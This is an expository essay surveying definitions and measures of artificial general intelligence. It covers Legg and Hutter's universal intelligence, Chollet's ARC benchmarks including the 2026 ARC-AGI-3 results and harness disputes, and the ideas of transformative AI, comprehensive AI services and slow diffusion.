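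AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment it might be in, giving more weight to simpler ones and to those that better fit what has happened so far. It works through all possible futures and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can do this, but researchers can approximate it. Wang and Goertzel describe Hutter's approach as an alternative to aiming at human-level AI, one that starts from a theoretical ideal.

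The formula scores an agent only by its rewards, however it gets them. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every answer in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter replied that if such a machine succeeded across a huge range of environments, they would not care that it used a table. They gave the same answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, because understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

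Legg and Hutter also disagreed with Pei Wang, who made limited resources part of the definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They did think efficiency was an important goal for engineers, and their formula favours agents that learn quickly from little experience. François Chollet later made this kind of efficiency central to his own definition.

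### Simple on which machine?

The length of a program depends on the language you write it in. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) point out that Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would make environments with list-like structures short to describe. Prolog, which is built around logic, would favour environments that follow logical rules. The formula therefore needs a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

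In the toy example, a different reference machine could describe A in 3 bits and B in 2. The specialist's skills are unchanged, but its score falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The generalist does equally well in A and B, so its score stays at about 0.244, nearly twice the specialist's.

The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weights, even though it matters little for many other purposes. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. That difference is negligible for a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent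 agents and simple reference machines.

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the problem can get. The paper describes an environment in which the first move AIXI would make brings a reward of 0 forever, while any other first move brings the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

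They also kept the scale's reference machine fixed and changed the one that sets AIXI's expectations. With an unlucky choice, AIXI initially assigns a high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine earns a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets evidence that this expectation is wrong. If the routine predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective", although Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among its strengths.

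Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a reference machine to have a short translator to some standard machine just moves the choice to the standard machine.

The proofs concern worst cases, so they do not show that ordinary programs would rank differently under different ordinary programming languages. But they do show that the mathematics alone does not determine the scale, so people have to choose a reference machine, much as they have to decide what counts as complex under Goertzel's definition.

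Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the mistake comes earlier, in scoring software on its own. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, so he regards such a score as meaningless and would assess the program, its body and its surroundings together. In his account, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and some more. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it cannot rank two systems that can each complete a task the other can't.

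### The no-free-lunch objection

According to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Suppose a program has seen the bits 0101010 and must predict the next one. If the two possible sequences, 01010101 and 01010100, are equally likely, noticing the pattern doesn't help. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded that universal intelligence was impossible.

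Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply, because their formula does not weight all environments equally. An environment that continues the pattern will usually have a shorter program than one that breaks it, so it gets more weight, and an agent that notices the pattern scores higher. They acknowledged that a broader theorem might limit every agent a computer can run, but they knew of none.

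The reply is correct, but it depends entirely on the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The real world has regularities, or learning would never help. That is a good reason to give some extra weight to regular environments, but it does not show that the weight should halve with each additional bit of complexity.

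In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet also asked whether human general intelligence is the top of some absolute scale or just a broad ability that is still fairly specialised. He argued that a valid measure of intelligence only makes sense within a frame of human values. Legg and Hutter wanted the opposite, and described their measure as "in no way anthropocentric".

### Turning the formula into a test

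Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it depends on finding the shortest program for something. That requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter still thought a definition could be useful. Mathematicians, similarly, define randomness and look for better tests of it, even though no test can prove that a sequence is random.

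Legg and Veness built an approximation of universal intelligence called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, an eight-symbol programming language, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces a given short program more often than a given long one, so simple environments appeared more often without any need to calculate weights. They discarded programs that took too long to run. They also ran each environment with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

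Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs each. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random choice at the bottom, through several standard learning methods, to an approximation of AIXI at the top. The AIXI approximation lost its lead in shorter runs because it was slow to learn. Small changes to the set-up made little difference, which is some evidence against the worry about reference machines. But they tried only one language, BF, and described their result as one data point.

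Another criticism of the weighting, made in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), is that it favours very simple problems too heavily. Almost 40 per cent of the BF environments were programs of ten symbols or fewer. Under the exact formula, if chess took 1,000 bits to describe, the scores of two machines that differed only at chess would match to about 300 decimal places.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, therefore gave complex environments more weight. They also replaced K with a computable measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Their "anytime" test adjusts to the level of whoever is taking it, and the examiner can stop it at any point and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate if the test runs longer. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*,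 suggested using games as the environments.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others then compared people with Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The people did no better than Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments were too close to random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

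The researchers were probably right to blame the test when people seemed to score badly, but their verdict is awkward for the project. A measure with no human bias has to allow for that result, and Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would beat some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses. By blaming the test, the researchers were still using people to check whether a test of intelligence worked.

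### Rewards, goals and usefulness

Legg and Hutter used rewards in place of goals because many agents cannot understand instructions. A trainer cannot explain a task to a dog but can give it a treat when it gets something right. A drawback is that this method tests both whether an agent can work out what the task is and whether it can solve it.

Legg and Veness wrote that practically any problem fits this framework, from chess to "writing an award-winning novel". The reward is easy to program for chess, but for the novel someone would have to write an environment that measures how good a novel is, which may be as hard as writing one.

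Rewards also come from outside the agent, whereas a person's pleasure and pain are internal. Legg and Hutter made rewards external because a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could always give itself the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They admitted that a separate system for judging success would be more accurate, but made it part of the environment for convenience.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment's weight depends only on the length of its program, not on whether anyone wants its goal achieved or has put the agent to work. One of their environments rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down". An environment that rewarded curing patients would also be in the sum, but it would count for far less, because a program that simulates patients is much longer. Legg and Hutter expected a machine with a high score to have "many potential uses", but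 these are not part of the score. Gubrud had defined AGI by the industrial and military jobs it could do, but that criterion would make little sense for Legg and Hutter's scale, which was meant to include flies.

### Separating generality from capability

In the toy example, the specialist and the generalist had almost the same score, 0.25 and 0.244, although the specialist could do only one thing and the generalist a bit of everything. A single number cannot show this difference because it combines how well an agent performs with the range of tasks it can do.

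Goertzel called the mathematics elegant but thought its relation to general intelligence in the real world was still open to debate. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he wanted to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes measuring how well a system achieves goals relative to a chosen distribution of goals and environments. A second version of the measure divides the result by the computing power used.

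On such a scale, the assessor could base most of a hospital robot's score on hospital tasks. But if the assessor chose a narrow enough set of tasks, a narrow machine would look highly intelligent. Goertzel added a separate "degree of generality" to distinguish general from narrow AI.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, used difficulty to separate generality from overall performance. In their example, two agents each take six tests of four questions and get 15 of the 24 questions right. The first agent looks more general because it scores 50 or 75 per cent on every test, while the second gets full marks on three tests, 75 per cent on another and zero on the other two.

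Sorting the questions by difficulty shows that the second agent gets the easy ones right in every subject and fails as they get harder. The first agent makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong, which the original grouping into tests had hidden. On this view the second agent is more general, because a general agent can do all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty.

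They calculate capability as the area under the curve of the agent's success rate plotted against difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a capability of 5. So does one that solves half of the tasks at every level up to 10 and none harder, but the first has the greatest possible generality, because its success rate drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. A generic assistant that could do many kinds of simple task and nothing hard would have high generality and low capability.

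In a test of letter series, one person was more general but less capable than a specialised program. In another set of tests, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Unlike Spearman's *g*, these measures of capability and generality describe an individual, so they can be calculated without a population of similar machines.

They do need a measure of difficulty. One option is to derive it from the task, for example from its size or the memory it requires. Another is to count how many other agents fail, which makes the measure depend on the population of agents again. If those agents are people, long multiplication will count as hard and recognising a face as easy. A machine that multiplies perfectly but can't recognise faces will then look less general than it would on a scale built from the results of other machines.

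## Chollet's ARC tests: learning new skills rather than having many

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent the same credit for a skill whether the agent learned it or its designers built it in. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought this difference was the important one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like.

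Developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it built-in knowledge or training data. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, so a programmer could write down the best move for each one, or have a program record millions of games and copy the moves that worked. Either program would be very hard to beat but unable to play any other game. Chollet's larger example was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

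Chess had shown that a machine's skill at a game may come mostly from its developers' effort, so Chollet wanted tests that would be new to the developers as well as to the system. If a person has to describe each new puzzle to the program first, as with the General Problem Solver, the result partly measures that person's contribution.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, his measure is:

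intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far a task goes beyond what the system practised. It is 0 if the practice already contained everything the system needs. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it gets while practising.

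Suppose that several systems learn to send a company's letters to the right department, and all become equally accurate. The difficulty is 0.5. To add priors to experience, we can measure both in the same unit, the information in one sample letter.

| System | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 |
| Slow learner | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 0.0005 |
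| System with more built in | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 0.0005 |

The first two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after 10 letters and the other after 1,000. An ordinary accuracy test would rank them equally, but on Chollet's measure the quick learner is about 50 times as intelligent. The slow learner needed 100 times as many letters, but the ratio is smaller because the measure also counts prior knowledge against both systems. The third system also needed only 10 letters, but its developers had already given it most of the answer, so it scores no better than the slow learner.

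The final score is an average over many tasks, so a system that learned letters quickly and failed at everything else would do badly. The full formula also weights tasks by how much people value them and allows for different courses of practice. An example counts as experience only if the system could still learn something from it. If a system sees the same letter twice, the second viewing counts only if it hadn't learned everything it could from the first.

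Nobody can calculate Chollet's full formula exactly, because he defined its terms using the shortest program that solves a task. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. It is also hard to say how much relevant knowledge a brain or a trained model starts with.

Some people doubt Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for all of the "sprawling intuitive notion". An old doctor who knows medicine thoroughly but has become slow to learn new things would score low on Chollet's measure. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, and Chollet wanted to measure the fluid kind.

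### How an ARC puzzle works

In practice, Chollet kept priors and experience small instead of measuring them. He created a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. He kept 200 of them private so that nobody could train on them.

The puzzles require only what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, which people seem to have from very early in life. It includes simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things act with a purpose. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the test-taker sees only about three worked examples of it.

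Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output and apply it to a new input. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, in which R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

| | Input, top row | Input, bottom row | Output, top row | Output, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · | · · · | · · R | · · · |
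| Example 2 | · · · | B R · | · · · | · R B |
| Test | · · B | R · B | ? | ? |

In the first example a red cell moves from the left edge to the right. The rule could be "slide everything to the right" or "mirror the grid from left to right". The second example rules out sliding, which would have kept the cells in order and given · B R. The grid must have been mirrored, so the answer is B · · in the top row and B · R in the bottom row.

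Real ARC puzzles are larger, with up to 30 cells a side and ten colours. In one, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the test-taker has to find the shape that appears most often. Every cell of the answer has to be correct, and in the original version the test-taker had three attempts. A person solves an average puzzle in about 30 seconds.

Chollet acknowledged several weaknesses in ARC. He had no measure of how hard it was to generalise to each puzzle, the puzzles might be less varied than they looked, and marking answers only as right or wrong lost information. He also had not shown that a high score predicts success at anything else.

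### From 20 per cent to a solved test

Early programs did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" and "fill". Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a later competition.

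Making language models bigger hardly raised their ARC scores. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on far more text than any person could read, scored only about 5 per cent. The best entry in that year's competition reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model to the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

In December 2024 Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 worked through a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI had trained the version he tested on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet called o3 a breakthrough but did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

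ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same kind of grids, but the rules have several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The Foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent and cost 20 cents per puzzle.

AI systems took little more than a year to reach high scores on that test. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 per cent in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85 per cent, the level needed for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. According to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, her system used open-source AI and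 had no internet access.

Some of this progress may have come from training on large numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet described. A computer can check ARC answers automatically, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that models had seen a lot of ARC data. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC or which number stood for which colour. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning, calling 3 "green" and 6 "magenta".

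### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The Foundation counted two games as too similar if one program could beat both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

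The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count as actions; thinking does not. This brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, since moves are a rough measure of experience. The first two tests fixed the amount of experience in advance, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how much a player needs.

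The score for each level is the number of actions people took divided by the number the AI took, squared. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent.

People can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, which was the Foundation's condition for accepting a game. An ordinary person would probably fail some of them. The human standard for each level comes only from players who completed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the standard at launch as the second-best of the ten players, but by April the Foundation was using a player nearer the middle. Scores from different months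 are therefore not strictly comparable, and Claude Opus 4.6 is listed at 0.25 per cent in one account and 0.50 per cent in the other.

No leading model scored above 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent soon afterwards, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 per cent, as ARC Prize reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

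### Astra's two scores

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls which information carries over between turns; this memory turned out to matter a great deal.

After each move in the Foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI objected to this in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in the standard harness. OpenAI reported 38.3 per cent after running it again with two settings from its ordinary service, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material when the conversation gets long.

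Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge about it, was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. By September the Foundation was reporting results both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning state. The two scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but at the setting used for the standard harness, Astra still scored 98.6 per cent with the adapter.

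Other models show similar gaps.

| Model and month in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The best standard score is 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher figure to the software around Astra. That seems only partly right, because much the same settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol to just 38.3 per cent two months earlier. A large part of the gain must therefore have come from the new model. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. It only lets the model keep its own reasoning, as the human players could.

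Harnesses can also give a model real help. In one of the Foundation's early tests, researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Astra scored 99.9 per cent across a set of games that its developers had not seen, so a few game-specific tricks are not a plausible explanation.

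When its reasoning was preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next.

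Astra cost much more than human players, however. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while human players cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Chollet's formula does not count computation, though he mentioned that a measure could also include time, energy or risk. Leaving it out makes a big difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

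### What a perfect score means

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It sees each ARC test as a way to find a gap between AI and people. A machine that fails at something untrained people can do is not yet AGI by this definition. Passing a test means that gap has closed, though others may remain.

ARC Prize therefore called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call it AGI, although other people did. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The critic Gary Marcus largely agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he found the system impressive but wrote that the key question was how robust its models of unfamiliar situations are, and he expected it to have many problems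 with open-ended real-world tasks.

In December 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This avoids having to choose one final test, but it makes the answer depend on how inventive the people devising the tasks are, and failing to find a gap doesn't prove there isn't one.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require original ideas. These tasks could fit Chollet's criterion poorly, because most people also find it hard to come up with original ideas. If the test includes tasks that ordinary people cannot do, failing it will be weaker evidence that a machine falls short of AGI.

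### Are the puzzles themselves a narrow task?

Chollet designed ARC as an alternative to tests of a single skill, but solving small puzzles on coloured grids may be a single skill too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, objects that a definition built so tightly around one class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

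The 2026 competition provides some support for this. One entrant trained a model from scratch with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), a tiny number by current standards. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private puzzles. A model that small can probably do very little else. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1, asking whether a system that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems or can only produce the one correct grid.

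The Foundation's best answer is that scores on its tests have reflected important changes in AI. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while language models grew enormously, then jumped when models learned to reason before answering. Those reasoning models later became useful for programming, which would be a strange coincidence if ARC only measured skill at grid puzzles. But newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, as Krakauer pointed out about other benchmarks, so scores on almost any hard test would have risen over the same period.

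Chen built her system to win this competition, so its score of 91.25 per cent is mainly evidence of her ingenuity and her method. A similar score from a model that people also use for law, medicine and programming is better evidence of generality, provided that its developers did not prepare it for the test. The Foundation tries to count only systems without special preparation, but it can't inspect everything a company used in training. Outsiders can't work out the "experience" term of Chollet's formula for Astra, because a company could have secretly trained its model on thousands of games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3.

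## Transformative AI: a definition by effect alone

The ARC tests measure what a machine can do, whether or not anyone puts it to use. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, planned to make the risks of AI one of its main causes, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, needed to explain which future AI would matter enough to justify that. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

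Open Philanthropy judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. Karnofsky therefore started from the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could cause changes as large. He set aside whether a machine would be conscious because it had no bearing on the answer.

He took AGI to mean a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a machine would probably be transformative because it could do most jobs, but he thought AI that lacked many human abilities could be transformative too. A system that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. A major advance in surveillance might also be transformative, depending on how governments used it.

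Karnofsky admitted that his definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

1. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition.
2. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
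3. It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the third is purely about effects. The second is closer to Nilsson's employment test, and a machine could meet it even if every government banned its use. Karnofsky noted that neither the shorter definition nor the longer one strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. Mixing capabilities with effects makes sense for a funder, because it is too late to prepare for an industrial revolution once anyone can confirm that it has happened.

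Other people called technologies "transformative" more loosely, and Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" of what it meant.

### Degrees of transformation

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. One, by Horowitz, describes ability without mentioning effects, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The paper also cites an early example of the economic approach. In 1965 Simon, one of the designers of the General Problem Solver, discussed machines that could replace people in any function of an organisation, and did so in purely economic terms.

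Their own account starts from practically irreversible changes, which no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity is an example, since abolishing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. But the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is also very hard to dislodge, so irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. They therefore added breadth, which is how many parts of life the change reaches, and extremity, which is how large it is, and used these to distinguish three levels.

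| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance technology, or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Better language models, or systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
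| Radically transformative | The same, and enough to shift the measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks, as one system or many |

Here "narrowly" refers to the range of a system's effects, which can differ from the range of tasks it can do. A very general system could transform only warfare, for example, and a fairly narrow one could in principle affect most of life.

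Karnofsky's term matches the bottom row of the table. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the same words for the middle row, so "transformative AI" can now mean AI with an impact like electricity's or a much bigger one. They also define each level by the *potential* to cause a change, since nobody can know the outcome in advance. That makes the scheme more useful for planning, but it requires judging what a machine could do to a society that hasn't adopted it yet.

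### Many services instead of one agent

The bottom row allows for many separate systems that together do most of the work in an economy. Eric Drexler, who had earlier popularised the assemblers that worried Gubrud, developed this possibility in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He noted that people mostly used AI as separate services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. If the range kept growing, the services together might eventually cover nearly every task. He called this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. In a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he had explained that the C "does the work of the G in AGI".

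Like the "big switch" that Ernst and Newell had discussed, a fixed collection of services would fail at any task its builders had not foreseen. Drexler's solution was to include the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. Different services interpret the request, ask the hospital to clarify it, suggest a design, build and test the scheduler, and later monitor and upgrade it. The finished scheduler can only schedule, but if a law firm then asks for a search tool, its request can go through the same steps.

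Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis seems to contradict this, since it implies that a collection of specialists would never amount to AGI. Much of the disagreement depends on where you draw the boundary of the system. The scheduler isn't general, and neither is the service that tests it. But if you count the development process together with its products, the whole can take on tasks that nobody planned for, which is what most definitions of AGI require. Drexler's report didn't settle the separate question of whether anyone could build such a process out of narrow parts.

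In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be harder to build. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* similarly criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many purposes.

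Drexler still defended the rest of his position. He argued that developers do specialise general models for particular jobs, and he knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable group of task-focused ones. The example of language models shows that narrow services were not the easiest route to wide-ranging ability, but it doesn't show that that route was impossible.

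### A general machine with little effect

A system can also be general without being transformative. It might cost more than the people it could replace, as Astra did on the ARC games. Its use might be illegal, or its developer might not release it. Even if it is cheap, legal and on sale, firms may take years to learn how to use it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put most weight on slow adoption. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay they published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and its use affected the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expected no obvious point at which a system becomes AGI, and they expected its economic effects to depend on diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations take up a technology.

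Diffusion takes time because people have to design useful products, train staff, reorganise work and change laws and habits. Electric power is the standard example. As Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate, factory owners had arranged their buildings around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

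Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. In their example, a society refuses to let AI run large experiments on people, so no AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher there, however capable it is. In the wider economy, they expect the slowest sector to limit growth and people to move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They conclude that nobody can tell on the day a system is released whether it will transform anything, so declaring it AGI can only be meaningful in retrospect.

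This is a good argument against expecting sudden prosperity or mass unemployment on the day a company announces AGI. But the conclusion about the term holds only if we care about AGI because of its impact. Legg, Goertzel and Chollet wanted to know what makes a machine intelligent, and by their definitions a machine that nobody used could still qualify.

### Could AI shorten the delay?

Electric motors could not rewire factories by themselves, but AI might be able to do some of the equivalent work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems could help with their own deployment. They add that software spreads through the internet almost instantly, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. However, signing up is easier than using AI extensively. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve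 staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

A stronger reply is that if AI can do the work of scientists, inventions that would have taken decades, including better AI, might arrive in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as computing costs and data that people have to collect in the real world. They also deny that a shortage of new findings is what holds science back. But they grant that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might then cause some sudden effects even if wide adoption remained slow. They want early warning systems for it, and argue that definitions of AGI don't help, because a machine could be AGI and still be far from improving itself.

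Faster research would not by itself shorten a clinical trial or retrain a hospital's staff. It would matter most for inventions that need few adopters. The atomic bomb was one, since a single government could build and use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the bomb's immediate effect, but their essay leaves military AI aside. Karnofsky's first description, AI that develops some other transformative technology, covers such inventions. The diffusion argument is therefore more convincing about offices and factories than about weapons.

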